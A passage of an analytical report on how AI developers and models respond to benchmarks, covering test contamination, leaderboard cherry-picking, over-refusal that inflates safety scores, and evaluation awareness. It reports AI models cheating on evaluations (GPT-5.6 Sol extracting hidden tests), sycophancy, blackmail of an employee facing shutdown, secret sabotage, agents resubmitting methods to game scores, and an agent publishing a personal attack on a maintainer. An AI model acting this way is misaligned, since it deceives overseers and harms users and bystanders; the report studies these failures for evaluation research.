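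The industry participants did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. They relied on deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, records of user activity, and user feedback. They kept changing these methods. One participant saw published safety benchmarks partly as public relations, because a bad score has no clear consequences.

If this were true everywhere, published safety benchmarks would hardly count as rewarded metrics at all. But Li and colleagues found their five participants mainly through their own contacts, and the benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health and bias. xAI's model cards rely heavily on published tests for biology and hacking. Companies may use their own methods for everyday harms, where they have plenty of user data, and published tests for weapons, where they can't wait for users to provide examples. ("Have AI developers fitted models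 to published tests?" is a separate question, with evidence of its own.)

### Which conditions hold?

The table compares performance pay with AI releases on six conditions that make gaming or neglect more likely.

| Condition | Performance pay | AI releases | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few measures | one exam in Chicago, 76 clinical indicators for British doctors | many tests plus expert judgement | mostly not |
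| Measures stay fixed | usually for a year or more | companies can change them for each model | mostly not |
| Known in advance | yes | to the company, though often not to outsiders | yes |
| A valuable decision depends on them | pay, jobs or a school's future | release, or access to some abilities | sometimes |
| An interested party scores them | often | usually | yes |
| They compete with other work | sometimes | companies publish little about it | unknown |

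Knowing the test in advance matters less when the company can also replace it. A carmaker had to tune its cars because it couldn't rewrite the driving cycle. An AI company with an unfavourable result can often choose a different test, regrade the old one or explain the result away, all of which take less work than retraining the model. Looking only for models tuned to a test would therefore miss much of what a company could do about an unfavourable result.

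Self-scoring also creates room for honest mistakes. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed that earlier cards had reported results for harmful requests in several languages when it had tested only the English ones. In the corrected test, Grok 4.1 answered 7 per cent of the requests with reasoning and 5 per cent without. Grok 4 Fast had scored zero on the faulty version. xAI found the error itself, but outsiders could hardly have done so because the questions are private.

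Outsiders can't check how many versions most AI companies tested before publishing a result, or how much weight the companies' leaders gave it. They also can't see how safety staff divide their time, which they would need to know to detect effort diversion. Doran and colleagues could look for neglect in British surgeries because patients' records included care that earned no payment. AI companies publish no comparable record of the safety work that never reaches a model card.

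## Have AI developers fitted models to published tests?

AI developers have sometimes fitted models to published tests. The clearest case is from 2025, when Meta advertised a leaderboard score from a special version of its Llama 4 model, tuned to please the people who vote on the leaderboard. Developers have also trained models, perhaps by accident, on data that contained test questions, and on the kinds of question that appear in tests. But scores have risen steeply on newer tests too, and this sort of tuning probably doesn't explain most of that rise.

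Nearly all the evidence concerns capability benchmarks, which measure a model's skill at tasks such as programming or mathematics. High scores on these benchmarks have brought commercial rewards for longer than high scores on safety tests have. Truong, Wang and colleagues say in *Strategic Evaluation* that a model's place on a public leaderboard affects its developer's market position, investment and treatment by regulators.

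### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data included a test's questions or answers. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems and has also memorised the answers to 10 of the 100, picked at random. It would have solved about six of those ten anyway, so its score rises from 60 to about 64.

Developers can fit models to published tests without intending to cheat, because they train on enormous amounts of internet text, which includes published tests and their answers. Careful developers search for overlaps between their training data and the tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions to find identical passages, near-copies and similar meanings. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that searching only for identical text misses paraphrased questions, and that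 test material can also arrive through datasets derived from the benchmark.

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from a larger benchmark. Each problem is a real bug in open-source software. The model gets the code and a description of the bug, and must write a fix that passes automated tests it can't see. The original fixes are public, so developers can easily train models on them by mistake.

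OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an experiment on contamination. GPT-5 prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 rounds per problem to elicit what they had memorised. For at least some problems, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's reference number.

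GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them to the models being tested, but OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this. The experiment shows that contamination occurred in all three companies' models, but not how many points it added to their scores, because OpenAI published examples rather than a count.

### Faulty questions

OpenAI's audit also found many faulty problems, which people often confuse with contamination. Engineers reviewed the 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in at least 59.4 per cent of them. In some, the tests rejected working fixes for lacking a detail that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

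The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems that OpenAI audited, which it chose because models struggled with them. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If nobody could pass those 82 honestly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 per cent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the previous six months, so there was little room to improve.

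Faulty tests make a model look worse than it is, and contamination makes it look better. Contamination can also let a model pass a faulty test. If the test requires a name that the instructions don't give, a model that has seen the original fix can still pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an unmentioned setting called "edit_only", and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

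OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later in 2026 audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Contamination was much rarer than in the older benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Some tests were too lenient, so an incomplete fix could pass.

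### Practising the kind of question

A developer can remove every test question from its training data and still prepare a model for the test, as a teacher prepares students for a multiple-choice exam by setting multiple-choice exercises. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task" and says it isn't malpractice. The paper examines how much this affected two benchmarks that were very influential between 2022 and 2024, MMLU (multiple-choice questions about many subjects) and GSM8K (mathematical problems that take several steps).

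Researchers compared 56 models, allowing for the computing power used to train them. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave all 56 the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests to prepare them for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematical problems to prepare them for GSM8K. The older models caught up, and the remaining gap of about half a point on each benchmark could easily have been due to chance.

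Another experiment suggests that the newer models were better at the multiple-choice format and were not simply remembering answers. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, older and newer models did about equally well when the researchers counted as each model's answer the one it assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When they rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with all the options listed, the newer models scored much higher than the older ones.

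Skill at multiple choice is of little use outside exams, so improving a score by training that skill is close to gaming. The mathematical result is harder to interpret, because practising problems may teach a model real mathematics, and older models' ability to catch up with a little practice doesn't make that skill less real. The study also covers only models whose developers disclosed how much training data they used, and those models are now old.

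Truong and colleagues argue that the incentive to specialise remains even if no test questions leak. In their model, a developer that knows which tasks count has no reason to work on the others, much as in the multitask model. The result is theoretical, and they don't measure whether developers have neglected any tasks.

### Choosing which version to submit

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a request, see answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 per cent of their match-ups.

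The Arena ought to be hard to prepare for, since users can ask anything they like, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and did not have to publish the scores of those they dropped. Meta had 27 private versions on the Arena shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. The paper examined data from about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

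As in the Grok 4.1 example, luck alone can raise the best of several scores. Suppose a company tests ten identical models, and luck in the voting typically moves each score by 10 points either way. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average, or about 20 points too high if the company tests 27 models.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

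LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two scores for the identical models were within each other's margin of error. That is true, but a company that can choose which score to keep benefits from this kind of error. LMArena's better argument is that the advantage shrinks towards zero as people keep voting after the release. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which means winning about 52 per cent of battles.

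Singh and colleagues' larger estimates come from a simulation and are inconsistent. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another, although more versions should give a larger gain. LMArena also points out that the size of the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, so neither figure measures what happened on the Arena.

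The two sides also disagree about whether the policy was fair. LMArena says that it published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena is defending its own policy and many of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

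If the versions really differ, fresh votes won't remove the whole advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit, because the Arena helps companies find their best model. Whether the winner is the best model depends on whether the Arena's voters like the same things as the people who will use the model. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply on social media didn't address cherry-picking, which he thought gave companies a strong incentive to game the system.

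### Where the 112 per cent comes from

The figure of 112 per cent in *The Leaderboard Illusion* comes from an experiment on training with the Arena's data, though it is sometimes cited as the advantage of testing many versions privately. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with Arena conversations making up none, 30 per cent or 70 per cent of the final training data. They compared each copy's answers to 500 difficult Arena questions with those of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

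| Share of Arena data | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, a relative gain of 112 per cent, took the model from losing most comparisons with a fairly ordinary rival to winning about half. LMArena objects that an AI model, not people, judged the answers, and that the test used a fixed set of 500 questions rather than the live Arena. Singh and colleagues had already reported that rankings on this set correlate very closely with the Arena's. But a correlation across models doesn't show that training on Arena data would raise a live score by as much.

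MMLU scores didn't rise, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that the gains are specific to the Arena. The result doesn't quite support that conclusion, because a model that has practised on real users' requests may well get better at answering other users, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test, wouldn't measure that improvement.

Private testing on Arena gives a company data it can train on, because the company sees the requests that users send to its models. Seven per cent of the requests from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

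### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement, which Willison reproduced, claimed a score of 1,417 on the Arena for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the version Meta chose entered the leaderboard in second place. The version that people could download was a different one.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version. According to The Decoder (2025), that version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. Meta said it tries out many versions.

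The downloadable version did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it finished below several older models, and quotes a user who found it in 32nd place. If LMArena is right that lucky votes add about 11 points, they can't explain the whole gap between 2nd and 32nd, so most of it probably came from the tuning.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and had other complaints about Meta, but his account fits what LMArena had already shown about the Arena.

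### When the model cheats

A model can also raise its own score during a test without anyone at the company deciding to game the test. This made it almost impossible for METR to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time. It defines a task's length as the estimated time a skilled person would need to complete it. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take that person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this doesn't mean the model works for two hours.

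METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its trial submissions, and in another it extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

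| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for cheating. Leaving the attempts out removes the data on several of the longest tasks, which matter most to the estimate. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

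METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR didn't establish why the model cheated so much. Training that rewards a model for passing automatic checks could plausibly teach it to look for ways around them. METR also thinks that the instructions and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats.

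### How much of the progress is real?

Large gains on a newer test are harder to attribute to memorised answers. On SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The broken tasks can't explain this rise, because they were there throughout. Even if OpenAI's reviewers were right that 34 per cent of the tasks were broken, and the best model passed all of them, it must also have passed sound tasks making up 46 per cent of the benchmark, about twice the entire earlier score.

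Developers may have trained their models on this kind of task, but many customers want models to fix software. In the terms of the multitask model, useful work then raises the score. If developers neglected other abilities to do this work, a programming benchmark wouldn't show it.

Older evidence also suggests that preparing for tests only partly explains why some models score higher than others. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 56 models practice on the same kind of question, newer models no longer outscored older ones of the same scale, but models trained with more computing power still scored higher.

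Like the spikes in the hospital data, a high score alone doesn't prove gaming. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) urge the same caution in *EvalSafetyGap*, their review of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety. They also cite an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks could no longer separate the best models well. That can happen because developers tuned their models to the tests or because the models got better.

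### What carries over to safety tests

These cases show that developers respond to public scores when the reward is large enough, and that a company can do so without breaking a clear rule. None of them shows that a company has fitted a model to a safety test. Whether the methods used in these cases would also make a model look safer depends on the kind of test, because a company wants a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities and a good score on tests of behaviour.

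| What happens | Dangerous-capability test | Behaviour test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and good answers leak into training | looks more dangerous | looks safer |
| The company trains on that kind of task | looks more dangerous, and may be | looks safer, and may be |
| The company reports only the most favourable version | looks safer | looks safer |
| The test rejects correct answers | looks safer | can look better or worse |

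Contamination is a much smaller worry for a dangerous-capability test than for a programming benchmark. If a model has memorised the answers to a virology test, its developer will be too cautious, if anything. Faulty questions are the greater danger, because they can hide a real ability. They matter in programming tests too, since OpenAI uses the results of those tests in its safety decisions.

Selective reporting can make a model look safer on either kind of test. Outside researchers discovered Meta's 27 versions because they could collect battles from the public Arena, but companies' own safety tests leave no such public record.

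## Do better safety scores mean safer models?

A better safety score can mean a safer model, but the score alone can't show this. Some safety tests mostly measure general ability. Training can also improve a model's behaviour on one test and hardly anywhere else, or improve what the tests cover while something they leave out gets worse. Researchers have found examples of each, as well as training methods whose benefits carried over to new tests.

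### Scores that rise with general ability

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, is a popular test of whether a model tells the truth. A model that knows more will score higher, even if nobody has tried to make it more honest. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how many safety benchmarks have this problem.

They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score for each model. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, zero means no relationship, and −100 per cent means the reverse order. Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at about 68 per cent on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability that strongly hardly measures anything separate.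 In the table, a higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating social groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | refusing harmful requests worded to get past safeguards | −31% |
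| Sycophancy | not repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP (cybersecurity part) | lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting a general gain in ability as progress on safety. One of their examples involves BBQ, a test of social bias. It includes plain comprehension questions for comparison, and Google DeepMind reported the results on those questions as a safety metric. Those scores have a 77 per cent correlation with capability.

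An improvement in a safety score can be real even if the score correlates highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever the cause. But the improvement is a poor guide to other dangers, because the more capable models that did well on ETHICS and TruthfulQA were also more sycophantic and knew more about cyberattacks. A company could make its models seem safer as they get larger by publishing only the first two results, or more dangerous by publishing only the last two.

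The formula for a score can matter as much as the questions. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, takes the gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), squares it and averages over all the answers, so lower is better. Suppose one model states 100 per cent confidence in every answer and is right 90 per cent of the time, while another states 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time. The second is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24, worse than the overconfident model's 0.10. Across real chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone.

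A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would have one too. The models in the study are also old. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, found that models of similar ability had very different safety scores. Among models with a capability score of about 0.8, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.99 for safety, xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. One of the audit's correlations was −0.45 across its first 21 models but 0.07 across 19 added later, so a pattern found in about 20 models may not hold for others.

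### An update that tried too hard to please

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before launching the update. Automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered deliberate misuse. Some experts who tried the model by hand felt it was slightly off, but their testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI chose to trust the good results over a few testers' unease and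 launched the update.

A change in training was probably part of the cause. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and people sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first explanation, which a user copied to OpenAI's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

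The user trial was a poor check because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. OpenAI judged such trials by how users voted, which of two answers they preferred and how they used the model. If training teaches a model to win approval, a trial that measures approval will show an improvement whether or not the answers are better.

Here an untracked outcome became worse than in the previous version, which is stronger evidence of harm than a shortfall against an ideal. But OpenAI gave no rates of sycophancy, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was. The account also contains no sign that staff diverted effort to the rewarded metrics. OpenAI was already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that research part of its release checks. Sycophancy could have been measured, since Ren and colleagues had used a benchmark for it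 the year before.

Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence is indirect measurements or testers' impressions. The second change is probably more useful for catching the next unexpected problem, because a tester can notice something that nobody has written a test for. But outsiders will find it harder to check a decision based on impressions.

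### Refusing more to look safer

A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test of whether it refuses harmful ones, but it would be useless. Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about what dose of a painkiller is dangerous.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) measured how much over-refusal can raise a safety score. They had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to make other models safer. In one experiment, each team of agents tried to raise a small model's score on a single jailbreak benchmark. The researchers rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

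Someone who saw only the jailbreak scores would have preferred the rejected methods. On the HarmBench benchmark, they closed 80 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the accepted methods closed 29 per cent. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95 and 43 per cent. But in the worst case, the model complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests.

A larger experiment trained GLM-4-32B, an open model, against ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Another version had the highest score, 48.0, and did better than the first on nine of the ten, but it refused more. An AI judge rated over-refusal in each conversation from 1 (none) to 10 (refusing a plainly harmless request). The first version averaged 1.05 and the second 1.87. If every bad refusal were rated 10, an average of 1.87 would mean bad refusals in about one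 conversation in ten. The conversations were designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the rate for ordinary users could be quite different.

The rule was strict, allowing no measurable increase in over-refusal. In the same experiment on a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, it excluded a version that scored 42.8, while the best accepted version scored only 38.7. The excluded version's average rating was 1.03, equivalent to the worst kind of refusal in fewer than one conversation in 200. Some companies would accept that much over-refusal in exchange for the higher score.

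Safety and helpfulness don't always compete, though. The accepted version of GLM-4-32B improved on all ten kinds of misbehaviour, achieving between 9 and 54 per cent of the possible gain on each. In a week of searching, the agents found larger overall gains only by making the model refuse more, but Chen and colleagues think a better method may exist. The experiments can't show whether companies have eased the trade-off in their newest commercial models.

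### Training on scenarios like the test

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put models in fictional ethical dilemmas. In the best-known one, a model with access to a company's emails learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to expose the affair.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's attempts to fix this. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well. Later they used examples in which the model also reasoned about its values. Finally they used conversations less like the test, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice.

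The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over the blackmail test and two tests of whether it would sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
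| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two methods look equally good on these tests, but they differed on Anthropic's broader automated assessment, which covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of the same work, reports that training on prompts very similar to the test did not improve results on the broader assessment. The model trained on advice did best, although its dataset was about 1/28 the size of the larger set of similar dilemmas.

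Training on similar dilemmas therefore raised the score more than it improved the wider behaviour the test was meant to measure. In effect, this gamed the test, even though Anthropic had published the failure itself and was trying to fix it. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. They still think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one jailbreak.

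Anthropic used the similar dilemmas in training two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is weak evidence by itself because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many ways. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence because each version started from the same model.

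Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice worked so well because it taught the model the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour. The quality of the examples also mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the principles that Anthropic has written for it. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

Models can do well on the old dilemmas and still have similar faults. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran new simulations with models from six companies. Some models secretly altered an experiment they had objected to, or helped a user hide financial misconduct. But the researchers were deliberately searching for failures, and all the Claude models they tested came after Anthropic had changed its training, so the results can't show whether fixing the blackmail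 problem made anything else worse.

### Checking fixes for side effects

The automated researchers in the study by Chen and colleagues could also raise a test score without fixing the fault it was meant to measure. In the main experiments, the agents worked on ten faults in small open models, one at a time. The faults included deception, sycophancy, social bias and privacy violations. Each training method's score was based on three to five benchmarks for the fault.

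The score was a geometric mean, which makes it hard to do well by concentrating on one benchmark. With three benchmarks, it multiplies the shares of the gap closed on each and takes the cube root. A method that closes 30 per cent of the gap on every benchmark scores 30 per cent. One that closes 90 per cent on the first and nothing on the others scores zero, although its ordinary average is also 30 per cent.

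The researchers then made four further checks.

1. They rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.
2. They tested the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.
3. They had another AI model hold conversations of up to five turns with it, designed to provoke the fault.
4. They repeated the training on a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

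For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for the conversations improved behaviour in nearly all of them, and the gains on the hidden benchmark held in the larger models. These results are much better evidence of real improvement than a rise in the original score.

Using several benchmarks seems to have been important. When agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2 per cent of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third. In the single-benchmark jailbreak experiment, the average change on benchmarks the agents had not worked on was close to zero.

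Even with several benchmarks, a small rise in the score could accompany worse behaviour. In the conversations about deception, where a lower rating is safer, the untrained model was rated 7.5. A method near the bottom of the ranking slightly improved the benchmark score but was rated 8.1. A method in the middle brought the rating down to 5.4, and the top-ranked method did no better, at 5.7. For prompt injection, the untrained model was rated 8.7, a middle-ranked method 2.5 and the top-ranked method 2.1.

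Most of the benefit therefore came before the top of the ranking, as we would expect if the agents were over-optimising the benchmarks. But Chen and colleagues tried only four methods for each of these two faults. Small models trained for half an hour may also have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn.

Researchers who work on one fault at a time could miss that a fix for deception makes sycophancy worse. The experiments on ten kinds of misbehaviour at once found few serious side effects of this kind. Of 340 versions of GLM-4-32B, 116 improved on all ten. Although 135 became at least slightly more willing to give harmful help, only two versions failed the check for a significant decline on any of the ten. However, the agents in these experiments were trying to improve the same conversation ratings that the researchers used to judge safety, so the result is less independent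 than one from a hidden benchmark.

In one experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65 per cent, using only about 2,400 examples. The released version, with all of Anthropic's training, scored 72 per cent. The agent was trying to raise this alignment score, so coming close to the released version on it doesn't imply that the model it trained behaves almost as well in ways the score doesn't measure.

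The agents also tried to cheat. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to score higher by chance, much as a company can test many versions on a leaderboard and keep the best. None of the 39 became a reported result, though the monitor may have missed others.

All of this work concerned faults that already had benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, and so lead to false confidence. This danger is greatest where there is no reliable test for checking the work.

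### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, weakens the link between test results and behaviour in real use. Suppose a model does something harmful in 10 per cent of real situations, but recognises 60 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. If it behaves as usual in the rest, testers will see harm in 4 per cent of runs. If the next version recognises 90 per cent of tests, they will see harm in 1 per cent. The model will look four times safer although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

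Lynch and colleagues counted how often models stated that a situation might be a test. In their simulation of a model sabotaging research, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro said this might be a test in 12 of 20 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5 of 20. Each of the other ten models, from five companies, said so in at most 2 of 20. These rates come from one scenario that the researchers adjusted with particular models in mind, so they don't show how often each model recognises tests in general.

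Awareness of being tested did not make Gemini 3.1 Pro behave well. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a test and 4 of the 8 where it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model that suspects a test might even behave worse than it would in real use if it treats the situation as fiction. Kutasov and colleagues think something like this happened in the blackmail test, where Claude seemed to continue the prompt as a dramatic story about an AI.

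Counting statements about tests also misses cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs without such statements, but acknowledge that this can't rule out subtler awareness. They cite earlier reports by Anthropic and by OpenAI with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, on the possibility that models behave differently when they recognise a test.

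Training can add to the problem if it teaches a model to recognise a test instead of behaving better. In the experiments on ten kinds of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues guarded against this by rejecting any version that showed more awareness of being tested than the original model. Publishing a test creates a similar risk. The Claude models that Kutasov and colleagues tested had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so they could not have read about it. Later models may have, so a low rate of blackmail is weaker evidence about them.

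### What the incidents of 2026 can show

AI agents have also misbehaved outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Lynch and colleagues describe another case, in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code from a programming agent acting as a volunteer contributor. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. It was running on OpenClaw, software that gives a model broad permissions and tools.

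Published accounts suggest that in 2025 safety checks were often better suited to chatbots than to agents. At OpenAI, the tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, while tests for deception mainly tracked progress. According to Kutasov and colleagues, nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour for Claude 4 consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. But Anthropic did find the blackmail problem while assessing Claude 4 during training, and OpenAI was working to extend its tests of misbehaviour such as deception.

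These accounts don't show which tests the agents in the two incidents had passed. An incident can happen because no test covered the behaviour, because the model behaved better in the test than elsewhere, or because the company knew of the risk and accepted it. It can also depend on who sets up the agent, since a developer can't test every combination of tools, permissions and instructions. Even a missing test is evidence that effort was diverted only if staff would have written it had they not been busy with tests that counted towards a release.

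Some harm is also hard to catch with the usual tests. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that developers are good at noticing a shocking answer but less prepared for harm that builds up over a long series of ordinary steps. A model might pass a test of each step even though the steps together are dangerous. The paper presents no new measurements, so it can't show how common this is.

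The number of incidents can rise even as models become safer. If ten times as many agents are at work and each is half as likely to cause harm, there will be five times as many incidents. To tell whether agents have become safer, researchers need to know how much work the agents did as well as how many incidents they caused.

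## Which changes to the tests reduce gaming and neglect?

Evaluators can hide part of a test, replace it regularly, lower the stakes or add outside checks. All of these can reduce gaming or neglect in the right conditions. They also have drawbacks, usually that results become noisier, harder to compare or harder for the public to check. The case for hidden tests comes mostly from mathematical models, while outside checks have a better record in schools, hospitals and car safety.

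### When to announce what a test covers

An evaluator that can't test everything has to decide whether to reveal what it will test. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares this to police deciding whether to reveal where they will check for speeding.

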